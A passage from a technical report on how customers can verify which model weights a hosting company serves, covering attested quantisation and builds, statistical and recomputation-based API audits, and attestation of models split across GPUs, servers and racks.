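These settings vary widely among honest providers. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes undocumented temperatures, penalties on repeated words and default system prompts as ordinary deployment choices. The same researchers had earlier found such a penalty on a model developer's own service. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also reports large differences in stability among providers of nominally the same model, and within single providers.

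### Trusting the converter or hashing its output

The simplest way to handle conversion is to commit to the published file and trust the converter, which is part of the measured software. Modelwrap works this way. The verifier needs only one weight commitment, whatever GPU the operator uses, but someone has to read the conversion code and know which path it takes on that hardware.

Autotuning adds a small risk. The host decides when the virtual machine gets processor time, so in principle it could slow down one implementation while the autotuner is timing it and influence which one the autotuner picks. The autotuner can only pick implementations that the measured software contains, but in TensorRT 10 those could differ in precision.

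Alternatively, the operator can convert the model once, hash the result and serve it from a hash-checked disk. The hash is then closer to what the GPU runs, and the server starts faster because it doesn't have to convert the model. This also works for TensorRT, since the operator can run the same engine for months even if nobody could rebuild it exactly.

But the new hash has no visible connection to the published file. A customer can confirm that the engine is the same as last week's, but not that it came from the model they ordered. Each type of GPU may need its own engine and reference value. A cautious auditor also can't load the engine to test it, because NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* warns users never to load an engine from a source they don't control end to end.

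Separating the compiled program from the weights makes verification somewhat easier. PyTorch's documentation for its TensorRT tools describes compiled engines that are saved without weights and that several fine-tuned versions of one model can share. A verifier could then check one hash for the engine and another for the weights, but would still have to trust the step that combines them.

Some software finishes compiling the model only after serving starts. According to PyTorch's *Engine Caching* page, TensorRT-RTX compiles at inference time and can save the results to disk for later runs. That cache should stay on storage that only the virtual machine can change. Otherwise, the host could try to alter compiled code that no measurement covers.

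### A signed record of the conversion

A TEE can also sign a statement that a particular output came from a particular input. The most complete design for this is PAL\*M, from Chantasantitam and colleagues. It treats preprocessing, training, fine-tuning, quantisation, evaluation and inference alike, as operations with inputs and outputs to hash:

1. A requester names an operation and supplies a challenge and the inputs, or says where to find them.
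2. The confidential virtual machine reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them.
3. It runs the operation, using the GPU where necessary.
4. It hashes the outputs and obtains the GPU's attestation token.
5. It ties the operation, the challenge and the hashes to report data, and obtains a quote.
6. The requester passes the quote to the verifier, who gets the expected hashes from an authority it trusts.

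For quantisation, the statement is

M′ = Opt(M, tokenizer, settings)

where M is the original model, M′ is the converted one, and Opt is a method from a known list. The evidence contains a hash of each item, including the method's name, with optional entries for an adapter, a dataset and the GPU's token.

Statements of this kind can form a chain. Suppose one quote records that quantising the published model, with hash A, produced a file with hash B, and a later quote records that the model with hash B answered the customer's prompt. The customer can then connect the answer to the published model without seeing the quantised file or repeating the conversion. Another run might have produced slightly different bits, but this doesn't break the chain, because the first quote records the hash of the file that this run produced. The same approach would suit TensorRT engines.

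On their TDX and H100 prototype, Chantasantitam and colleagues quantised Llama-3.1-8B with AutoAWQ and averaged five runs. The time rose from 773.8 to 812.9 seconds. They report this as an overhead of 4.81%, which, like their inference figures, is a share of the longer time. As a share of the original time, it is 5.05%. Hashing and attestation took about 29 of the 39 extra seconds, and the researchers suspect that stalled transfers to the GPU cause the gap they see in tests of this kind. This overhead occurs only once for each converted version, so it is negligible.

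The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol's description for possible attacks, and confirmed that an attacker who controls the host can't forge or replay evidence. Their model treats the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit and doesn't check whether the conversion code is correct.

The quantisation test also has a gap. The researchers say it involves no dataset, but AWQ normally chooses its scales by running sample text through the model. A verifier would want the hash of that text as well, because an operator who could choose the text freely would have some influence over the result. The hash could go in the statement's optional dataset entry.

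Model size is the most serious limit. The design assumes that the weights fit in one GPU's memory, which is 94 gigabytes in the prototype. This rules out a 554-gigabyte model such as Kimi K2. The researchers suggest quantising larger models further, or applying their order-independent product to weights that stay on disk, but they tested neither for this purpose. Splitting a model across several GPUs raises other difficulties.

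### Treating a conversion as a software build

Compiling ordinary software poses the same problem. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders changed the company's build server so that it added malicious code to updates, even though the source code was unchanged. A compromised conversion server could likewise merge an unapproved adapter into the published weights.

Reproducible builds are the standard defence, but making every tool deterministic is hard. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image (Hugenroth, Mayrhofer and colleagues, *Attestable builds*, 2025).

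One proposal is to run the build in an isolated machine whose software the hardware can attest. A trusted program in that machine downloads and hashes the source, runs the build in a sandbox so that the project's scripts can't tamper with the record, and hashes the result. The hardware then signs both hashes together with the machine's launch measurement. A prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves added 42 seconds to start-up and about 14% to build times, or up to 68% with a hardened sandbox. It built large projects such as the Clang compiler without changes to their code.

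The quantisation statement in PAL\*M is essentially an attestable build in which the published weights are the source and the converted weights are the binary. Imamura makes this connection explicit by allowing the source to be any data, including model weights. A certificate ties together the hash of the source, the hash of the build configuration and the measurement of the result. The verifier sees only hashes, so a developer could use the method for a secret model.

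Verifiers still need a reason to trust the builder itself. Arko and Asad (2026) address this in *Kettle* by making their build tool and its virtual machine image reproducible. This would be a good compromise for model conversion, because only one small converter would have to be reproducible, rather than the many large models that pass through it.

An attestable build doesn't show that the tools are free of malicious code. Imamura acknowledges that if the approved quantiser contains code that plants a backdoor, the TEE will still sign an accurate record of the build that planted it. But a converter is easier to read than a full serving program because it is much shorter.

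A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything about its secret inputs, so it could replace trust in the processor's maker. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) applies the idea to compilers. For language models, such proofs have been too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

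Another approach gives the weights a mark that survives conversion. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each layer so that secret test inputs produce a hidden signature in its output, and repeats the adjustment after quantising. A TEE on the device then checks a few randomly chosen layers at intervals. If an attacker has replaced 4 of 32 layers and each check samples 4, a single check misses the replacement 57% of the time, but ten checks all miss it only 0.4% of the time.

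The watermark from Zhang and colleagues isn't much use to the hosting company's customer. They designed it to stop resellers from putting other models on a manufacturer's devices, and they assume an honest operating system. Adding the watermark also changes the weights, so a marked model is no longer the published one.

### Judging a model by its answers

Customers can also test the answers without the operator's help. They have some reason to do so, since a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights in an audit cited by *One Token Is Enough* (2026).

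API-TAIL is designed for a provider that sends only a fraction of its requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model and uses it to score every answer the provider returns:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here, s measures how unlikely each token is under the claimed model, H is the average value of s expected under that model at that point, and σ² is the variance of s. An answer generated by the claimed model should score near zero. The auditor adjusts a single temperature for the whole batch, to allow for the provider's unknown settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. The provider fails if there are more of these than honest configurations would normally produce.

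The researchers set the alarm threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and tested it on 26 real services that they judged honest. They then simulated dishonest services by replacing 10% of the answers. Each audit used 200 requests.

| Claimed model and requests | Highest false-alarm rate | Substitution detected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary requests | 0.2% | 69% |
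| Gemma-4-31B, up to 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ordinary requests | 6.9% | 100% |

These are good results for an audit that costs less than 16 US cents in fees and takes a few minutes on a GPU. Two earlier tests, adapted to the same calibration, detected none of the substitutions in the short-answer settings.

The table uses one main substitute for each model, which for Qwen is the previous release as served by an outside provider. When the researchers took the same release from its developer's own platform, the test never caught a 10% substitution in ordinary requests, and it caught a 25% substitution in only 7% of audits. The way a provider serves a substitute can evidently keep the test from detecting it.

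API-TAIL also isn't meant to catch quantisation. The researchers counted services with 8-bit weights as honest and analysed those with 4-bit weights separately. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* does look at this case. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model with the 16-bit original, and concludes that detection depends on both the model and the test prompts. If a fraction ε of answers comes from the 4-bit version, and each of those gives itself away with probability q, an auditor needs about

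m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

queries to keep the chance of missing it below δ. With a quarter of the answers affected, a 20% chance of noticing each, and δ at 5%, that is 60 queries. With a 1% chance of noticing each, it is about 1,200.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) defines a false positive as rejecting a service that runs the claimed model under the reference configuration. This excludes honest providers that use a different system prompt, so they could still be falsely accused even if the published false positive rate is low.

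Checking whether a service has changed since yesterday is cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 services for more than four months, using the probabilities that some providers return for each token. The researchers estimate the cost at 14 cents a year per service. They detected 37 changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets similar sensitivity without those probabilities, by finding prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied, so that a tiny change in the weights changes which one the model picks. Neither method can identify the model that was running when monitoring began.

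### Recomputing answers exactly

An auditor who has the weights can do better than a statistical test by running the same prompt and comparing results. But machines running the same weights often produce different results, because rounding makes a sum depend on how its terms are grouped. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, because each sum rounds back to 100, but it gets 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). GPUs split long sums into pieces, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the split depends on how many requests the GPU is processing at once. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a customer's result, and occasionally a word. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model ran one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

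*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that little of this is random. When the GPU type, software versions, quantisation format, batch size and division of work among GPUs were fixed, repeated runs usually matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards. The exceptions came from GPU programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Qwen 3 8B in GPTQ format gave identical results with the GPU program Marlin, but not with the one vLLM uses when Marlin is switched off.

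Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. When tested on separate blocks of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it matched every intermediate value compared. An auditor could therefore demand an exact match, provided the operator records the conditions of each run, including the batch size. The auditor would only need to check a random sample, because recomputing 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one in a thousand.

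Exact recomputation tests the values in GPU memory, which a file hash can't do. But it requires the auditor to have the weights in the format the server runs, so the auditor still has to account for conversion.

Operators can also make results independent of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published GPU programs that do this, and *Vosti* (2026) reports that vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek have since added related modes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) estimates that the original version reduces throughput by about 61.5%, while Cankaya gives a figure of about 20%. The lower figure may describe single calculations and the higher one a whole server. DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its version.

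An auditor who doesn't know the provider's exact set-up has to allow some tolerance. The method of Karvonen and colleagues keeps it small by having both sides use the same random seed. The server adds seeded random noise to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the correct model scores two tokens 2.0 and 1.5, and the noise is 0.1 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1 and 1.9, so an honest server picks the first token. If a quantised model scores them 1.8 and 1.7, the totals are 1.9 and 2.1, and the server picks the second. The auditor records a gap of 0.2, the difference between the two tokens' totals under the correct model, and averages these gaps over many tokens.

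Honest servers match the auditor's choice for more than 98% of tokens. On the three models tested, of up to 30 billion parameters, the method separated 4-bit from 16-bit weights almost perfectly within about 300 tokens when the auditor's set-up matched the provider's. Rounding the model's working memory of the conversation to 8 bits took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers pooled results from different GPUs and treated them all as honest, they could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on the largest model. One alternative serving program differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit memory did, so they left it out of the honest group. An auditor must also decide how much variation to allow.

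Shared randomness also makes cheating harder. A provider can adjust a quantised model's temperature until its answers are as surprising, on average, as the original's. This reduced a simpler test to near chance, but the seeded comparison still worked. A related method compares compressed internal values instead of the tokens themselves. It can detect 4-bit weights from the values for only two tokens, but the provider has to send those values. The method also can't show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could run the correct model over text from any source and submit the resulting values.

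Recomputation works best alongside a quote and a GPU report, which supply many of the conditions the auditor has to match. If the measured server also records batch sizes, the auditor can require exact agreement on a few sampled answers. This test, for which the auditor needs the weights, checks whether the GPU is running the weights it received.

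## Models split across many processors and servers

Large models don't fit in one GPU, so the serving program splits the weights into shards, each held by one processor or server. If a single confidential virtual machine controls all the shards, splitting weakens the customer's argument only slightly, because the measured software that reads the verified files also splits them. If several servers hold the shards, each server produces its own quote, and the customer also needs evidence that the servers that produced the quotes are working together on one model.

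### What each GPU holds

There are three main ways to split a model, and operators often combine them.

Tensor parallelism gives every GPU a slice of every large matrix. Suppose one row of a matrix is (2, 3, 1, 4) and the input is (1, 0, 2, 1), so the full result is 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 8. If GPU A holds the first two weights and GPU B the last two, A gets 2, B gets 6, and they must add these results. Asad and Grunseid explain that the GPUs perform such an addition, called an all-reduce, in every layer at every step. The GPUs therefore need a very fast connection.

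Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or server some complete layers. One server might hold layers 1 to 30 of a 60-layer model and pass its results to a second server that holds layers 31 to 60. This needs much less communication, because each token's data crosses between the servers once instead of at every layer.

Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a gate that picks a few of them for each token. If each layer has 256 experts and the operator has 16 GPUs, each GPU can hold 16 experts from every layer.

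Under all three methods, no GPU holds data whose hash the developer published. Developers publish large models as several files, also called shards, and GPT-OSS-120B comes in 15. But the file boundaries don't match anyone's GPU layout, and moving from four GPUs to eight changes every slice.

Splitting a model across GPUs is a small problem for attestation when they are all in one server. Slicing copies numbers without changing them, so it is no harder to reproduce than fusing matrices, and the measured loader determines which slice goes to which GPU. The customer still needs only one CPU quote and one root hash, plus a report from each GPU. Intel's attestation service returns an overall result for a batch of GPUs and details for each one. An overall pass means that every GPU on the list is sound, but it doesn't show how they are connected.

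### Why valid quotes don't add up

If the hosting company splits a model across several servers and sends the customer a valid quote from each, the customer can conclude that several genuine machines started approved software and that each checked some weights. The quotes alone don't establish that the shards together form the model the customer ordered, or that the prompt went to those machines and no others.

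Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, gave a conference talk in June about extending attestation to whole racks. They said the industry still has to solve several problems, including binding separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can relay or substitute a part.

To get from several quotes to one system, a designer has to add four things:

- A shard manifest, which lists every position in the group, the layers or slices that belong there and their hash. Its own hash serves as the weight commitment for the split model.
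- Proof of membership, so that each quote identifies the group and the position that the machine occupies.
- Keys that bind the members, so that each machine exchanges data only with the other machines in its group.
- A measured coordinator, which assembles the group, and a measured router, which passes customers' prompts to it.

The manifest needs a visible link to the published weights. Anyone who has the weights can split them with the same software and compare hashes. For secret weights, a TEE can sign a record of the splitting, as it can for quantisation.

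A hash-checked disk can avoid the need for separate shard hashes. Each server sets up the complete disk image with the published root hash and reads only the parts it needs, and dm-verity checks only those blocks. The manifest then needs only one root hash and the layers or slices for each position. Every server needs access to the whole image, which takes more storage, but the customer can compare a single published hash.

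### Assembling a group

One possible design, sketched below, combines the four additions using the quote fields that Intel and AMD processors already have.

1. The coordinator starts in a confidential virtual machine, reads the manifest and picks a long random number to identify the group.
2. Each server creates a key pair inside its own confidential virtual machine, loads its shard and checks it against the manifest.
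3. The server requests a quote whose report data is H(group number || manifest hash || position || public key), and sends the quote to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator checks every quote and confirms that exactly one server occupies each position. It then sends all members a roster of positions and public keys.
5. Members open encrypted connections only to keys on the roster.
6. When a customer sends a challenge, the coordinator hashes it together with its TLS key, the manifest hash and the roster, and requests a quote with the result in report data.

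The customer can check only the coordinator's quote and rely on the coordinator's code to check the rest, or ask for the members' quotes and check those too. Relying on the coordinator is far more practical when a group has dozens of machines, but the customer must then trust it to have checked that the other quotes were recent, because the coordinator chose the random number in them.

A router between the customer and the coordinator also needs to be attested. Otherwise, it could send nine prompts in ten to the attested group and the tenth to a cheaper model. Tinfoil's attested router is one way to prevent this.

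### Three groups that should fail

Suppose a hosting company splits a 60-layer model across two servers, A and B. A holds layers 1 to 30 of the current version, and B holds layers 31 to 60 of last spring's checkpoint. Both hashes are on the developer's list of approved shards, because each version was current at some point. A verifier that compares each quote with that list accepts both, although nobody has released or tested the combination. A manifest that allows only one hash at each position prevents this.

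In the second case, A and B are both correct, but the company has placed between them a third server that has no quote. This server receives A's results, alters them and passes them on to B. Checking the manifest does not expose it, because both positions in the manifest are filled correctly. Encryption stops the attack. A encrypts its results for B's attested key, so the extra server cannot read them, and B would notice if it changed them.

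In the third case, the company runs two complete groups, serving the standard model on A1 and B1 and a customised version on A2 and B2. The customisation changed only the later layers, so A1 and A2 hold identical shards. The customer collects quotes from A1 and B1, which match the manifest for the standard model, but A1 is sending its results to B2. The quotes are genuine and recent, even though they cover a different pair of machines from the one handling the customer's request. With a roster, A1 refuses the connection because B2's key isn't listed.

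If both groups were serving the same version, swapping B1 and B2 wouldn't change the answers. It could still put one customer's data on a machine promised exclusively to another customer, and any log of which machines produced an answer would be wrong.

| Case | Separate quotes | With a manifest | With a roster and keys as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older checkpoint on one server | Missed | Caught | Caught |
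| Unquoted server in the path | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Members swapped between groups | Missed | Missed if the quotes come from the right machines | Caught |

The last column depends on the members' software. If A's measured program accepts connections from any key, the roster is only a list.

### Eight GPUs in one confidential machine

A single confidential virtual machine with several GPUs avoids most of this, because one measured program loads all the shards. But the GPUs exchange data over NVLink and through switch chips called NVSwitches, and that traffic doesn't pass through the virtual machine. NVIDIA has protected it differently in each generation.

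On Hopper, encrypting NVLink traffic would require sending it through each GPU's copy engines, which would slow some programs down. NVIDIA therefore created a separate mode, Protected PCIe, which leaves NVLink unencrypted and treats it as trusted. Even if a customer needs only two connected GPUs, the operator must give all eight GPUs and all four switches in the server to one virtual machine so that no other tenant shares the connections.

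The customer can check the arrangement with NVIDIA's verification tool, which counts the GPUs and switches, confirms that each is in the right mode, and checks their evidence. Finally, it tests whether they are connected in the expected way. According to NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, a successful run establishes, among other things, that every device's measurements are valid and that the topology is secure.

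A reply in NVIDIA's forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that someone with physical access could still read the data in transit. It adds that equipment for decoding NVLink is probably hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary. This is reasonably reassuring if the attacker is a casual thief, but less so if it is a company that owns thousands of these servers.

According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys while running. To get new keys on a long-running server, users have to shut down the virtual machine and start another. For a large model, that means loading and checking all the weights again.

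Blackwell's NVLink has built-in encryption hardware. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reports running eight-GPU B200 systems with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. The feature arrived some time after the chip. The August 2025 release notes still limited each confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU, although a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur that month described support for up to eight.

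Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting the links between four B200 GPUs reduced bandwidth by 11 to 18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They put the bandwidth loss for collective operations such as all-reduce at about 10%, but they report a fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is nearly 16%.

The effect on a whole model is smaller. For MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3% with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs and by 1.5% over four. The four-GPU version produced 94% as many tokens per second as the eight-GPU one. An operator who splits a model across more GPUs than necessary therefore gains little speed, loses a larger share of throughput to encryption and has more GPUs to attest.

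The kind of split also matters, especially for long prompts. When Asad and Grunseid lengthened the input from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% on a set-up that divided the attention matrices between GPUs, but fell from 11.1% to 1.9% on one that didn't. The two set-ups used different models and numbers of GPUs, so the split may not explain the whole difference, but the results are consistent with tensor parallelism sending more encrypted traffic as prompts grow.

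### Partitions and the switches behind them

Blackwell servers can also divide their GPUs among several confidential tenants. Yin and Wang tested this on a B300 server whose eight GPUs share two NVSwitches. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the switches before each virtual machine starts. It offered 15 possible partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two each and eight with one each. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

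In a test of a two-GPU partition, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second inside the confidential virtual machine, about 45 times the speed measured from the virtual machine to a GPU through a single context. Without NVLink, the GPUs' communication software fell back to an ordinary network connection at around 10 megabytes per second, which is far too slow for tensor parallelism. When two tenants ran side by side, each saw its own two GPUs and no others.

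Yin and Wang tested the larger partitions less. Four GPUs reported healthy connections, but a problem with the container software kept programs from running on them. A Fabric Manager bug blocked the eight-GPU tests. Other evidence suggests that the larger partitions work. Asad and Grunseid served models on eight confidential B200s, and NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server. At 8 bits per weight, that model needs about 397 gigabytes of memory, more than any single B300 has, so it would have to be split across GPUs.

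Not all software offers this choice of sizes. With NVIDIA's Kubernetes tools, which many operators use to manage servers, a confidential virtual machine that uses more than one GPU must still take all the GPUs in the server, according to the tools' *Release Notes*.

Yin and Wang also found that a tenant can't verify which Fabric Manager program set up the partition, how the operator configured that program, or what is in the routing tables that tell the switches where to send data. The host controls all of these. The tenant can verify its CPU quote, each GPU's report and mode, and the health and layout of the connections as they appear from inside the virtual machine.

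| Mode | What one virtual machine gets | Traffic between GPUs | Evidence about the switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | One GPU | None | Not needed |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Eight GPUs and four switches | Unencrypted | Switch reports and a topology check |
| Blackwell, several GPUs | A partition of 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Health and layout as seen from inside |

Blackwell's links are therefore better protected than Hopper's, but the customer knows less about what controls them. How much this matters for identifying a model depends on the encryption. If a hostile host changed the routes, data might reach the wrong GPU, but that GPU shouldn't have the key to decrypt it. The computation would most likely fail rather than return a convincing answer from different weights. To confirm this, someone would have to repeat Yin and Wang's isolation test, which used correctly configured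 partitions, with deliberately incorrect routes.

The Fabric Manager bug shows that the routing information can be wrong even without an attack. The server kept out-of-date information about its partitions, which caused memory-mapping errors inside the virtual machine. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can be attested and having it sign the routing state.

Some of the parts needed to attest rack-sized systems already exist. NVIDIA puts a small control computer with its own TPM in each switch tray, and that computer measures its firmware, drivers and security settings as it boots. A customer could use these measurements to confirm that the switch tray started properly. The two TPM registers currently supported don't cover routing tables, which software writes after boot.

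### Connecting one server to another

When a model spans two servers, its data also has to cross a network. Large clusters normally use RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets a network card read and write memory without involving the processor. NVIDIA's GPUDirect version lets the card access GPU memory directly. A confidential GPU blocks this direct access. Asad and Grunseid describe a longer route instead, in which data goes from the GPU to its own virtual machine, then to the other virtual machine, and then to the other GPU.

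Software in the virtual machines has to protect the middle part of the transfer, between the two servers. The first GPU encrypts its results for its virtual machine, which decrypts them and encrypts them again with a key for the second server. The second virtual machine decrypts them and encrypts them for its GPU. Each transfer is therefore encrypted three times, but because the software controls the keys, it can accept only those in the roster.

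This is tolerable with pipeline parallelism. Suppose each token's data is a list of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits, or about 16 kilobytes. A prompt of 10,000 tokens then sends about 164 megabytes between the servers, which takes about 16 milliseconds at 10 gigabytes per second. Tensor parallelism across the same two servers would need at least 60 exchanges for every new token, one for each layer, and the delays would add up. Operators therefore have good reason to use tensor parallelism within a server and pipeline parallelism between servers.

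TDISP, the standard for admitting a device into a confidential virtual machine, could shorten the route. Asad and Grunseid expect that if both the GPU and the network card supported it, the card could again read GPU memory directly without leaving the protected area. In June 2026 that support wasn't available on their system. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU and the GPU must both support TDISP, and that any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through.

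TDISP protects the connection between a processor and the devices in its own server. It doesn't encrypt the cable to the next server or show whose machine is at the other end. To do both, the network card would have to encrypt RDMA traffic with keys that the members' attestation quotes cover. Attested hardware also needs updates. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, has warned that weaknesses in PCIe link encryption could let an attacker with physical access make a device accept stale or corrupted data.

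### A one-terabyte model on two kinds of server

Suppose the hosting company serves a model whose weights take up one terabyte. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model needs two servers. Their combined 1,280 gigabytes leave 280 for everything else, including the data stored for each conversation. If each server holds half the layers and uses tensor parallelism to split them across its GPUs, each GPU holds 62.5 gigabytes of weights.

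A B300 GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight has about 2.3 terabytes. The whole model fits on one server with 1.3 terabytes to spare, and each GPU holds 125 gigabytes of weights. The model would also fit in a four-GPU partition, with about 150 gigabytes left over.

| Evidence | Two servers with eight H100s each | One server with eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| CPU quotes | 2 | 1 |
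| GPU reports | 16 | 8 |
| Switches | 8 switch reports and 2 topology checks | Health and layout only; the host controls the routes |
| Weights | A manifest with two positions | One root hash |
| Group membership | A roster and a measured coordinator | Not needed |
| Network between servers | Encryption with keys from the roster | None |
| Router | Its own quote, if it is a separate machine | The same |

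The coordinator can run in one of the two H100 servers' virtual machines, so it doesn't have to add a third quote. Intel limits each request to eight GPUs, so the customer has to send two requests and combine the results.

The B300 server is much easier to verify. The customer has to accept the host's control of the switches, but avoids the problem of showing that two servers belong together, which requires several pieces of software to all be correct. A regulator who can influence how a company deploys a model should prefer the smallest number of confidential machines that will hold it.

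### Racks of 72 GPUs

NVIDIA's Rubin generation is meant to extend this approach to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, which gives the rack nearly 21 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for any model discussed so far.

NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks in the Blackwell generation used its Grace CPU. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as not available on Grace but supported on the later Vera CPU. A Grace-based rack therefore has no confidential virtual machine on the CPU side to control its GPUs. Rubin is the first generation for which NVIDIA describes a trusted execution environment covering a rack. This environment encrypts the connections between CPUs and GPUs and between GPUs, and uses TDISP for other devices.

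CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported the announcement from the CES trade show in January, with systems due from NVIDIA's partners in the second half of the year. NVIDIA's product page now describes the rack as in full production. The hardware is shipping, but that doesn't establish that a customer can already rent a complete rack in confidential mode and verify it. These descriptions come from the manufacturer, so an independent test like the one Yin and Wang ran on the B300 would be useful.

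NVIDIA calls the rack a single trust domain, but it is physically a set of separate computers. It has 18 compute trays, each with two CPUs and four GPUs. The talk by Nertney and Gilson covered NVIDIA's "multi-node solution" for this hardware and the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. NVIDIA's software still has to solve the composition problem within the rack, and the customer has to trust that software or check its results.

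NVIDIA can supply reference measurements for its own firmware and drivers, but it can't know the right hash for a hosting company's serving program or a laboratory's secret weights, so somebody else has to supply those. The company's claim that customers can verify that a rack's firmware, drivers and "running workload" match reference measurements from NVIDIA therefore needs qualifying.

A one-terabyte model would fit on a single Rubin tray, whose four GPUs have 1,152 gigabytes of memory. An operator might still spread it over more trays to serve more customers at once. The customer would then need the manifest and the roster again.

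### Separate servers for prompts and answers

Some operators divide the work by stage instead of by weights. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and in the decode stage it produces the answer one token at a time. The two stages use hardware differently, so running them on separate servers can make both more efficient. The prefill server sends the decode server a KV cache, which holds the intermediate results the model needs to continue from the prompt.

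Prefill and decode each need the complete model, so there are two sets of weights to verify. Suppose the decode server runs the right model and has a valid quote, but the prefill server runs an older checkpoint of the same shape. The older checkpoint's cache has the right dimensions, so the decode server accepts it, and the answer comes partly from weights the customer never approved. The decode server should therefore accept a cache only from an attested key whose quote covers the same weight commitment.

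Running the one-terabyte model this way on H100s takes four servers, four CPU quotes and 32 GPU reports. Speed is also a problem, because operators usually move KV caches directly between GPUs by RDMA. Asad and Grunseid therefore expect separate prefill and decode servers to be harder to run in confidential mode, but they didn't measure the effect on speed.

Shared caches raise the same question over a longer period. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, so an operator can store the KV cache for that text and let any server reuse it. If the host's storage holds the entries, the host could replace one with a cache from another model or another prompt. A measured server can prevent this by attaching a tag to each entry:

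tag = MAC(k, model hash || settings || prompt hash || cache data)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a checksum that only a holder of the secret key k can produce. Members of the group share k, and a server that reads an entry recomputes the tag using the model and prompt it expects. The settings should include any adapter and the number format of the cache. The check also protects against a newly updated server accidentally reusing a cache from the previous version of the model.

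Fetching a stored cache can be slow in confidential mode even within one server. When Yin and Wang restored 1.1 gigabytes of cache for each request, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Stopping the serving program, vLLM, from overlapping copies with computation cut the wait to 413 milliseconds, so most of the added delay came from vLLM and not from encryption.

### Replacing a server that fails

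A group of many machines won't stay the same for long. If a server breaks down, the operator will want a spare to replace it within minutes, and the quotes that a customer checked earlier will no longer describe the group.

The replacement server has to go through the same steps as the original member. It creates a key, checks its shard and sends the coordinator a quote for the vacant position. The coordinator then issues a new roster with a higher number, and members stop accepting the old one. They need to do this because the supposedly broken server might still be running with its old key, and the company could reconnect it later with an outdated shard.

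When the roster number changes, a cautious customer can request a new quote from the coordinator and check the new member before sending another prompt. Most customers will prefer to trust the coordinator's rule of admitting only machines that match the manifest, and to have each answer carry the roster number so that an auditor can later identify the machines involved.

The hardware can also change without any change of server. Technicians can replace compute and switch trays in a running Rubin rack, and the system reroutes traffic around a fault. NVIDIA's driver notes describe similar behaviour in earlier racks, which keep working at reduced bandwidth after losing a switch tray. According to the same notes, a GPU must by default be reset before it moves to another NVLink partition.

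A topology check done at start-up can be out of date even if every member still has its original key. A reset GPU loses its session with the virtual machine, so the driver must open a new one and attest the GPU again before loading any weights. A rerouted link does not show up in the GPU reports, which is another reason to want signed evidence from whatever controls the switches.

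## Relayed, outdated and forged quotes

A quote can pass every check and still mislead the customer. It may describe a different machine from the one answering the prompts, or a state that has since changed. In the worst case, it is forged and was never true of any machine. Relaying a quote can take almost no effort, and changing a machine's state may take only an administrator's command, but most known forgeries require physical access to a server.

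### When a different machine answers

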